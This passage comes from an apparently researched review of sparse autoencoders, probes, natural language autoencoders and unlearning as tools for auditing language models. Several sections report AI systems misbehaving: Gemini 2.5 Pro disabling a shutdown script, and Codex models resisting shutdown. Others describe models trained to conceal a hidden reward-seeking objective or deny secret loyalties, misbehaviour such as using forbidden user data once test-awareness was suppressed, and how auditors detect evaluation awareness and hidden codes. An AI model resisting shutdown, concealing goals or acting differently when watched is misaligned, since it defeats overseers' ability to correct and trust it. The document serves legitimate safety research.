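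Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, makes the same distinction based on the team's own experiments. He says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that SAEs were "pretty great" at suggesting explanations researchers had not expected, but did worse than steering vectors and linear probes when researchers already knew the concept.

The distinction fits the results, but it doesn't show that SAEs are the best discovery method. There are far fewer large standard comparisons for discovery than for steering or detection. People also disagree about how much discovery matters. Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding unanticipated problems, and expects more from cases where people know what they want to remove from a model's reasoning but have no data that isolates it.

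### Flaws in a dataset

The question-mark feature described earlier led Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind to discover that only the harmless examples in their data contained questions. The harmful and harmless examples came from different public datasets, which also differed in formatting, such as whether texts ended in brackets. The team rewrote the data to remove these differences.

Smith and colleagues are not sure they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes, unless they had read through the data. But Subhash Kantamneni and others had found similar flaws without an SAE, by looking at which ordinary texts activated a linear probe most strongly.

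Correcting the data also helped the linear probes, which would probably have done worse on new kinds of request if they had been trained on the original data. The later comparison, in which linear probes beat SAE features, therefore leaves out one of the SAE's contributions.

The flaw was in the data, so the SAE did not have to belong to the model the developers planned to use. Smith and colleagues suggest inspecting a dataset with a small open model that already has published SAEs before training a larger model on it, so that developers don't have to train a new SAE.

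### A game with a hidden objective

Something a model's developers have deliberately hidden is harder to find. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had teams of researchers look for it. This is the model from the previous section that recommended putting chocolate in soup.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model was made. Its developers first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented academic paper attributed to the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The biases ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, to harmful ones, such as a dislike of answers that tell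 people to see a doctor. The developers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

To win the game, an auditor has to find the motive that the odd behaviours share, not just notice one of them, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The motive is to do whatever the model believes reward models will score highly.

Success depended heavily on access to the training data. The SAE helped auditors trace strange behaviour back to the training documents that caused it, but they could also find those documents with semantic search, which matches texts to a query by meaning. A search for "reward model" leads almost directly to the invented paper. Marks later described semantic search as a good baseline in the game, and concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than researchers had realised, which makes interpretability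 less necessary for this kind of task.

Anthropic then had AI agents play the game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one trained without the documents about the invented paper.

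This result suggests that the SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching the training data. It also fits earlier evidence that dictionaries lack features for concepts that are rare in their training text. A developer auditing its own model can include the model's training data when training an SAE. But the documents behind a real problem may be too rare to produce a feature, or the model may infer a motive from many documents that never state it.

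### Suspicion of being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers test a model in simulated situations where it could do harm, for example by letting it discover information it could use for blackmail. If the model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, it may behave better and make the test less informative. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes a pre-release investigation of this problem.

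Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version of the model saved during the training that turned it into an assistant. The researchers checked that the SAE worked about as well on other versions, then used model diffing to compare an early version with the final one.

On artificial scenarios designed to tempt the model, the feature that increased most was one for "fake or suspicious content". A feature for machine-generated text ranked ninth. The top ten also included word fragments, colons in data files and JavaScript code, so people still had to pick out the features that mattered. The researchers measured the features only while the model read the scenarios, before it wrote anything, so the increase could not have come from the model's own remarks about being tested. The features hardly changed on ordinary documents.

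The researchers then suppressed 14 directions that might represent this suspicion, by pushing the activations the opposite way at every token. Ten were SAE features, and four were contrast vectors, each made from a single pair of prompts. In one pair, for example, one prompt described the situation as fictional and the other described it as real. The table shows the results on three tests.

| Test | Model said it was being tested | Misbehaviour, unsteered | Highest misbehaviour with suspicion suppressed |
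|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the artificial temptation scenarios, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model say less often that it was being tested, but only some of these interventions caused misbehaviour. Steering ten random features equally strongly caused none, so disruption alone does not explain the result. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios and in more than 40% of the research sabotage tests. The new model's suspicion that it is being tested therefore seems to explain part of its good behaviour, but rather little of it on the sabotage test.

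A direction could also represent both suspicion and ethical restraint, in which case suppressing it would weaken both. Anthropic considers this less likely, because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour and the features' examples aren't about ethics.

Suppressing "fake or suspicious content" also increased several kinds of bad behaviour in longer simulated tasks. In one, the model trained a system on user data marked "do not use", while acknowledging that this broke the rules. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions or suggestions and did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

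It is hard to say how much the SAE contributed to this success. Anthropic had also noticed that the model's outputs stated more and more often that it was being tested, so the features were not the only clue. Nanda credits the contrast vectors, which take far less compute to produce than an SAE, with making the model behave as if the tests were real. But somebody had to suspect evaluation awareness before writing the contrasting prompts, whereas the SAE comparison ranked the relevant feature first without anyone specifying it.

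The same comparison turned up no features for deception or secrecy. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model was not trying to fool its testers, but says these experiments cannot rule out that it was.

### Routine work on a model

*Qwen-Scope* uses features for more ordinary problems in model development. In one example, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked features by how strongly they activated on the faulty answer and found that a feature for Chinese text was very active. Suppressing that feature kept the answer in English.

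This fixed the answer without explaining the fault, because a feature for Chinese is active on Chinese text whatever caused the model to switch languages. The Qwen team also used language features to prevent the switching, by penalizing the activation of features for an unwanted language during fine-tuning. Endless repetition is rare in ordinary samples, so they amplified repetition features to generate examples of it, then used reinforcement learning to discourage it.

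Another use is to find benchmarks that waste effort because their questions are too similar. The team recorded which features were active at the last token of each question. If a benchmark has N questions that activate F different features between them, and n randomly chosen questions activate an average share cₙ of those features, its redundancy is

(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / F

If a benchmark has two questions that activate the same 50 features, one question covers all of them, so the redundancy is (1 + 1)/50, or 0.04. If the questions each activate 50 features with no overlap, one question covers half of the 100 features, and the redundancy falls to (0.5 + 1)/100, or 0.015.

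To test whether this measure of redundancy was useful, the team compared it with how quickly small samples of a benchmark's questions reproduced its full ranking of 26 model versions. Across 17 benchmarks, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.85. Developers could therefore use the measure to estimate which benchmarks they can shorten, instead of running many models on each one.

The team also compared benchmarks with each other. Of the features active on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 63% were also active on MATH, a harder set. Only 10% of the features active on MATH were active on GSM8K. They conclude that developers who use MATH can safely drop GSM8K, but the evidence doesn't fully support this, since more than a third of GSM8K's features were not active on MATH. Across pairs of benchmarks, feature overlap correlated with the similarity of models' scores at 0.68,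 or about 0.76 after adjusting for general ability.

*Qwen-Scope* also includes a filter for toxic text, which flags a passage if any of a few chosen features is active. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was above 0.90 in English. But choosing the features took 4,000 labelled examples, so the filter detects a known concept.

### Features for a whole reply

An SAE can produce too many candidates for people to check. With 50 active features per token, a reply of 500 tokens gives 25,000 feature activations, many of which concern grammar or particular words.

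In June 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme described an SAE that works on whole conversation turns. They average the residual stream over every token in a turn and train the SAE to reconstruct this average, so a turn of any length has one short list of features.

In a test of the turn-averaged SAE, Qwen2.5-7B was asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. It answered 95, although the correct answer is 88. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic. The strongest feature of the turn-averaged SAE was related to incorrect answers in number puzzles, which is much closer to what an auditor would want to know.

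Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged both kinds of feature on a larger set of turns. It preferred the turn-averaged features 77% of the time as a complete description of a turn. Using the features alone, it picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% of the time with ordinary ones, which often identify specific words.

A turn-averaged SAE could easily miss a brief event that matters for safety, because one token in a 500-token reply contributes only a five-hundredth of the average. The method suits a first look at many conversations, after which an ordinary SAE can show where in a reply a feature is active.

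### Turning activations into sentences

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, replace the list of features with text. They use two models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation x and generates a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor then estimates the activation from the description alone, producing x̂. Training reduces ‖x − x̂‖², the same error that an SAE reduces.

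The reconstructor learns by supervised training, with the true activation as the target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor recover the activation more accurately.

This objective doesn't require the text to make sense to people, and some early runs produced garbled text that still gave good reconstructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and write down what a language model might be considering at the end of each. Before the main training, they trained the two models to convert activations into these summaries and back. The reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance after this preparation and 60% to 80% after the main training.

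The two models might also have developed a private code hidden in normal-looking sentences. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The method has already helped researchers diagnose a fault similar to the one in *Qwen-Scope*. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language long before it switched. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Suppressing a language feature would not have revealed this cause.

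Descriptions can also reveal evaluation awareness that a model does not express. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of it on 26% of problems in a well-known programming benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. These percentages are useful for comparing tests but do not measure how often the model believes it is being tested. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each reply and counted the reply if the description of any sampled token mentioned a test. In the blackmail test, this method detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, because the sample often missed the relevant passage.

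### The game played again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model with the hidden objective and gave AI agents different combinations of tools. They trained both the natural language autoencoder and an SAE on the same layer, using general text that excluded the documents about the invented paper.

According to Anthropic, agents without access to the target model's training data found its hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time with the natural language autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations then included references to known biases of reward models.

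The SAE did not reliably help in any combination. It had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them, so an auditor could find a correct feature for every quirk and still not learn what caused them.

This is partly because the natural language autoencoder's two models started as copies of the target, so they had already learned the contents of the invented paper, while the SAE was trained only on general text. This advantage is fair in practice, because an auditor with access to a model's weights can copy them.

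The choice of layer is a more serious limitation, because someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to use. The researchers used a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained natural language autoencoders on a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

Access to the right data could also make either tool unnecessary. When agents could search the text from the first stage of training, they often searched for "reward model" and found the invented paper almost immediately, so the natural language autoencoder did not help further. It did help agents that could also search the later training data, who did worse because they expected the problem to be there and spent their time searching that data.

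Tools that read activations have done less well in tests on other models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. Interpretability tools sometimes helped an auditing agent, but the agent did best with tools that only converse with the target, especially those that used other models to generate many different prompts. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations, so results from a game built around an invented paper may be too optimistic.

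Anthropic found a similar result in CHIVE, a system that looks for changes to a prompt that would alter a model's behaviour. Agents read a conversation and judged whether a proposed change would have the claimed effect. Some could also use an SAE, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). None of these did better than an agent that saw only the conversation.

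### Plausible but false descriptions

A natural language autoencoder can write fluent descriptions that include made-up details. For example, one was given activations from a text about Korean historical records and named a specific chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors were common and did not become rarer with more training.

In the descriptions, claims about the general subject were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not consistently enough to show whether a particular claim was true.

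All of these checks test claims about what the text says, which anyone can verify by reading it. Auditors care more about claims such as "the model suspects a trick", which can't be verified that way. The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it might infer what a model in that situation would plausibly think and report this as if it were in the activation. The summaries used to prepare it could make this more likely, since Claude wrote them by imagining what a model might be considering.

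Editing a description provides some evidence that the descriptions are more than guesses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the description at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the rhyme with "mouse" or a related word. The original description therefore reflected something that influenced the next line, although many of the altered lines were clumsy.

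### What SAEs still offer

The strongest practical argument for SAEs is now that they take less compute to run than natural language autoencoders. A natural language autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes, so it is impractical for conversations of more than about ten thousand tokens. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors for the reinforcement learning alone. A trained SAE needs only a few matrix operations per activation, so developers can run it on far more text.

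SAE features are also easier to count and compare than descriptions of a model's state. A feature has the same direction in every conversation, and in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 study the researchers could measure its average strength in two versions of the model. Two descriptions of the same state may use different words, so someone has to decide whether they mean the same thing.

A feature's strength is calculated simply from the activation, which leaves little room to invent details. Its label can still be wrong, but people can test it on new texts. A model may also be unable to put some information into words. For instance, it might have a hidden behaviour that only a certain phrase triggers, and be unable to describe that phrase even though its activations respond to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that methods working directly on activations might find such a trigger where a natural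 language autoencoder would not.

The two methods can also check each other. In one test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a calculator rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph built from SAE features supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 that was active on the calculator's result.

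## Detecting or removing a concept that is already known

Developers who know which concept they care about, such as harmful intent in a user's request, can collect labelled examples and train a probe. An SAE is worth adding only if its features detect the concept more reliably than the probe does, or let developers remove it when simpler methods fail.

### Why a few features might hold up better

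An ordinary probe uses the whole activation, so it can rely on any pattern that separates the training examples, including accidental ones. In Google DeepMind's data, for example, question marks at first appeared only in the harmless requests.

An SAE probe uses feature strengths as its input, and a sparse one uses only a few of them. Researchers find the features whose average strength differs most between the two groups of examples, keep the top k, and fit a weight to each. If single features represented concepts such as violence or danger, a probe using only a few could pick up few accidental patterns, such as punctuation. It might do slightly worse on data like its training data, but it should do better on different data. People could also read the feature labels to see what the probe relies on.

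### Google DeepMind's test

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this hypothesis in March 2025 by training probes to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A request counted as harmful even if a jailbreak had made the model comply. To test the probes under distribution shift, the team used datasets that were not used in training, including harmless requests that chatbots often refuse by mistake.

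They also disguised some requests with jailbreaks, four of which appeared in the training data and two only in the shifted test. Some examples contained harmful text but asked for something harmless, such as the number of words in the text. The shifted test used new tasks of this kind, such as repeating the text in capitals. The dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind and 3,850 shifted test examples.

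The team scored probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5. An ordinary linear probe at layer 20 scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. The best single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit even the training set. With about five features, SAE probes nearly matched the ordinary probe on unshifted data, and with about 20 they fit the training set. But across sets of 2 to 50 features, their performance fell more on the shifted data than the ordinary probe's did, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

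One possible reason was that the Gemma Scope SAEs had not been trained on real conversations. The team therefore trained new SAEs on chat data and continued training the old ones on it. Both approaches helped about equally, but closed only about half the gap. Adding the probe's own training requests to the SAE's training data made no significant difference.

The team also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, which let the probe use every feature at once. With the original SAEs, this probe scored 0.002 below the normal probe on familiar data and 0.048 below it on shifted data. With the SAEs trained further on chat, the gap on shifted data was 0.039. The reconstruction error therefore contained information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar requests.

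Smith and colleagues considered four explanations for why the sparse probes lost:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even in a perfect dictionary. It may also be a vague idea that depends on the values of whoever labels the data, although it is then surprising that the ordinary probe held up so well.
- The concept may be simple, but the SAE's features may represent its parts badly.
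- Some of the necessary directions may be missing from the dictionary, so that the probe has to approximate them with other features.
- The dictionary may represent accidental patterns just as well as relevant ones, in which case choosing a few features gives no protection against them.

They guessed that several of these explanations were true at once. Bad or missing features would be a reason to train better SAEs, but it would be a more basic problem if harmful intent had no simple expression in features. The reconstruction results give some support to the idea that SAEs miss some directions. So does the artificial test in which Korznikov and colleagues found that most SAEs recovered less than a tenth of the true features.

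The team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority, citing this result and failures in steering, unlearning and other probing work. They also concluded that ordinary probes work well enough, and use little enough compute, for developers to use them as monitors for unsafe behaviour.

### The same question on 113 datasets

SAEs might do better on concepts other than harmful intent. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Most of their SAE probes used 16 or 128 features.

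Reporting only the best test score from many SAE probes will make SAEs look good by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues took five standard methods, chose the one with the best validation score for each task, and then measured its test score. They repeated this with SAE probes added to the options and checked whether the test scores improved.

With plenty of balanced data, the developer would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to be more useful when the data were poor, so they tried four difficult conditions:

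| Condition | Range tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Unbalanced data | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Shifted test data | 8 datasets, some in another language | SAE probes often worse than logistic regression |

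One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, with French translations as the shifted test. A feature labelled as mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, because it was not active on the French phrase. Some features do work across languages, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, but the living room feature's label did not indicate that it responded only to English. The researchers also had a language model rank features by how relevant their labels seemed, then dropped the irrelevant ones. This raised scores on two shifted tasks by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the losses caused by the shift.

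A single feature did have an advantage on a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. About 25% of the dataset's labels differed from those given by a panel of three language models. On those sentences, a feature for ungrammatical text matched the panel's labels much more often than logistic regression did, probably because a probe with one input has little capacity to fit wrong labels. Across all the sentences, however, the two methods matched the panel's labels about equally often, so the feature must have done worse where the panel's labels agreed with the original ones.

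Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes on a biology dataset, using each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues show how the choice of baseline can produce such a result. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Letting only the SAE probes read the whole text raised this to 19.6%. The figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also read the whole text, with learned weights for different tokens. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline.

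Newer SAEs have not clearly changed this. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight types published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight improvement over time that was not statistically significant. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses the same 113 tasks to test a method that makes features more consistent between training runs. The method detects concepts only about as well as the strongest SAEs.

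### A case where SAE probes won

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes an exception from 2025. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agent. Probes could not be trained on customers' real messages for privacy reasons, so Goodfire trained them on artificial messages, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B. On real messages, SAE probes found more of the personal information than ordinary probes did, even ordinary probes that could give some tokens more weight than others. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

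Goodfire sells interpretability tools, but it reports results that limit the claim. A much smaller language model fine-tuned for the task found as many exact matches as the SAE probes and more partial ones. On English-only artificial data, SAE probes had no advantage over ordinary ones. Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from those of earlier studies: the shift from artificial to real messages may have been larger, the task required classifying each token separately, and much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. Its SAE also had only 32,768 features, which may have reduced feature splitting.

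This success shows that the ranking can reverse, and that a developer with artificial training data and a multilingual product has reason to try both. It does not directly support the original hypothesis, because Goodfire's classifier received the strengths of all the features instead of a small set that a person could read.

### Whether a perfect dictionary would win

Marks objected that sparse probing is a poor test of SAEs. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, with nothing missing, a probe on a few of its features might not generalise much better than an ordinary one. On this view, Google DeepMind had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and they might not, however good the SAE was.

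Nanda replied that SAEs should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been satisfied if the SAE probes had been only slightly worse. A large gap suggested to him that the SAE had not found the right concepts, either because the model has no such concept or because the SAE was bad. He added that this experiment was only one of several reasons he had changed his mind.

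Another commenter on the post suggested that an SAE might correctly find the model's own concept of harmful intent, which could differ slightly from the dataset's. An ordinary probe would then do better because it learns the dataset's definition. A fairer test might be predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse. The model's own concept would matter to researchers studying the model, but a developer who wants to catch harmful requests needs the dataset's definition.

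Marks's objection applies to the sparse probes, but it does not explain the result for the probe on the SAE's reconstruction. That probe could use everything the SAE reproduced, and a perfect SAE would have lost no information.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied a setting where a perfect dictionary does outperform an ordinary probe. They created artificial activations from known concepts, trained probes on some combinations of concepts, and tested them on held-out combinations. A small example shows why an ordinary probe can fail. Suppose two numbers represent three concepts, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and at most two concepts are present at once. The probe has to report whether the first concept has a strength above 0.5.

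In training, the first and third concepts each appear only with the second, never with each other. The first number in the activation therefore always gives the right answer, because it equals the first concept's strength when that concept is present and is zero or negative otherwise. When the first concept appears at 0.9 with the third at 0.6, the activation is (0.3, −0.6), and the probe wrongly reports that the first concept is below 0.5. Someone who knows the three directions can still find the right answer, because no other pair of positive strengths produces this activation.

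In the experiments, a step-by-step search with the true directions was about 97% accurate on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. With up to 500 concepts, an older method that learns its own directions reached about 92%, compared with 83% for an ordinary probe, but with many more concepts it was less accurate than the probe. SAEs had no consistent advantage over ordinary probes at any size. Replacing the SAE's encoder with the step-by-step search did not help much, because the SAE had learned the wrong directions.

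These results weaken Marks's objection for data built this way, where every activation is a sparse sum of concepts and new combinations of concepts cause errors in a linear probe. Nobody knows how closely real activations fit that description. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested eight real text-classification tasks on Gemma 2 2B, where the older method averaged 95.8%, the ordinary probe 95.6% and a TopK SAE 94.6%. But the test data for these tasks resembled the training data, because no public benchmark of natural text holds out combinations of concepts for testing.

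### Removing a concept without labels for it

Marks thought it was a fairer test to let people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones a classifier may use. He had helped develop a method for doing this, called SHIFT. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) tested it on a classifier that had learned to rely on gender.

The classifier's task was to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using activations from Pythia-70M. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so nothing in the labels indicated whether to learn the profession or the gender. SHIFT then worked in four steps:

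1. The researchers used attribution to find the features that contributed most to the classifier's answers. There were 67.
2. A person inspected the texts that activated each feature and the words it promoted, and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession. Many concerned gender.
3. The researchers set those 55 features to zero.
4. As an optional step, they trained the classifier again on the same biased data with the features still removed.

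The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, gender accuracy is how well the classifier's answers predict gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
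| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining did almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, without using gender labels. The concept bottleneck also needs no gender labels. It lets the classifier use only the similarity between a text and a list of chosen concepts. The researchers could not interpret the neurons well enough to choose among them by hand, so they used the balanced data to select 55 neurons, but this still worked much worse.

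However, gender may be an unusually easy concept to remove. The Alignment Forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* describes a simpler method, deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies before training. A layer 1 probe trained on the same biased selection of people then reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% for the worst group. At layer 4, which SHIFT used, deleting the words gave 86.5%.

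The post also shows that most of SHIFT's effect came from features that respond to individual words. Removing only the ten features in the embedding layer, where the model first converts tokens into numbers, gave 85.6% accuracy, close to the 88.5% from removing all 55. A dictionary that captured only single words could therefore have done well on this task.

Marks agreed that this made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder problems, but said it did not affect the reason for developing it, which is that some unwanted signals cannot be removed by deleting a list of words. For example, a model might answer with what it believes is correct or with what it expects the user to believe, and the two may match in all the available training data. SHIFT could in principle separate them if the SAE has a feature for each. Another commenter doubted that this would happen often, since anyone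 willing to put so much effort into interpretability could instead create data in which the two differ.

The Alignment Forum post mentions promising results from similar methods on more complex datasets, but describes those settings as fairly artificial too. It proposes more relevant tests, such as improving a probe for deception or reducing a reward model's bias towards flattery.

### Unlearning

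The goal of unlearning is to remove a body of knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge from two small Gemma models. They chose features that were often active on text about the subject and rarely on other text, and clamped each feature to a negative value whenever it was active.

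Setting the features to zero was ineffective, so the model evidently did not depend on those features alone. Clamping several features at negative values suppressed much of the knowledge, but the side effects were similar to or larger than those of an existing fine-tuning method. When the two were compared directly, the SAE method harmed answers on unrelated subjects more than fine-tuning did, though it seemed to harm the prediction of ordinary text less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the intervention method would have to improve considerably.

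Later researchers have changed how they intervene. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) clamps features only under certain conditions, and other work uses features to choose which weights to change. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, tested whether larger dictionaries help. They taught four small models facts about invented authors, then weakened the features most specific to one author at a time. They measured

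selectivity = (rise in loss on the author to forget) / (rise in loss on the other authors)

A selectivity of 1 means the intervention harms both equally. The table gives averages over all layers.

| Model | About 4,000 features | About 64,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 3.48 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 5.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 6.06 |

Larger dictionaries clearly helped in the two largest models but not in the smallest. Hatua and colleagues think they helped because they separate the authors better. In GPT-2 Large, the overlap between features active on the author to forget and those active on the other authors fell from 90% to 80%, and it fell much further among the features most specific to the author to forget.

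More accurate reconstruction could explain part of the gain. In the procedure that Hatua and colleagues describe, the model continues from the SAE's edited reconstruction, without the reconstruction error added back. Suppose that error raises the loss by 0.5 on every author, and weakening the features adds another 0.5 on the author to forget. Selectivity is then 1.0/0.5 = 2. If a better SAE reduces the error's effect to 0.1, selectivity rises to 0.6/0.1 = 6, even though the features are no more specific. The study also didn't compare SAEs with other unlearning methods, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result.

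Neither Farrell and colleagues nor Hatua and colleagues changed the model's weights. A company that offers a model only through its own servers could still use this kind of intervention to block some answers, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without the SAE and recover the knowledge.

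## Whether a useful tool needs a complete explanation

SAEs leave a large part of most models unexplained, and researchers disagree about whether this makes them poor tools. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online discussion, one sceptic argued that current work is probably a long way from useful because it fails to explain much of a model's performance, although a new field can improve gradually.

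Bushnaq (2024) added in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the loss can make the gap look smaller than it is. A dictionary that captured half of a model's features, or even a tenth, might change the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. Suppose a model uses a million concepts, and the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.5. A dictionary with features for the 100,000 most common would lack 90% of the concepts but miss only about 0.2% of all concept occurrences.

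Nanda replied that nobody knows how to evaluate the quality of an SAE, but guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway. The argument for this view has three premises:

1. Many practical questions are about what drove one behaviour, not about everything a model computes.
2. A dictionary that misses much of the model can still contain the features that drove that behaviour.
3. Researchers can check whether it does by changing those features and watching what the model does.

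If these premises are true, people can use partial explanations now, however large the loss gap is. But each premise holds only for some tasks.

### Questions about one behaviour

Google DeepMind's study of a model that resisted being shut down shows how little of a model people sometimes need to explain. In the study, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved mathematics problems in a computer terminal and ran a command to get each new one. At some point, it received instructions warning that running the command again would shut it down before it had finished. The terminal also contained the shutdown script, and the model sometimes disabled it, even after receiving the message "please let us shut you down".

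The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused. It could not both finish the problems and let itself be shut down, and sometimes it prioritised the problems. When the team changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. They had explained almost nothing about how Gemini works, but they had a good answer to whether this behaviour was a sign of misalignment. The answer may not apply to other models. Palisade, another research group, found that some Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted shutdown even after the same clarification.

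This case is better evidence that partial explanations in general can be useful than that SAEs can, because the team never examined the model's internals. To be worth using, an SAE has to reveal something that reading the model's reasoning does not.

Nanda expects more questions of this kind. If a model put a serious security flaw into important monitoring code, for example, people would need to know whether it was confused or did it on purpose. He doubts they would respond properly without a rigorous account of what happened and why.

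Developers also face decisions that depend on a behaviour being absent. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, the company named four outside organisations that would evaluate its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims it will assess:

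- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

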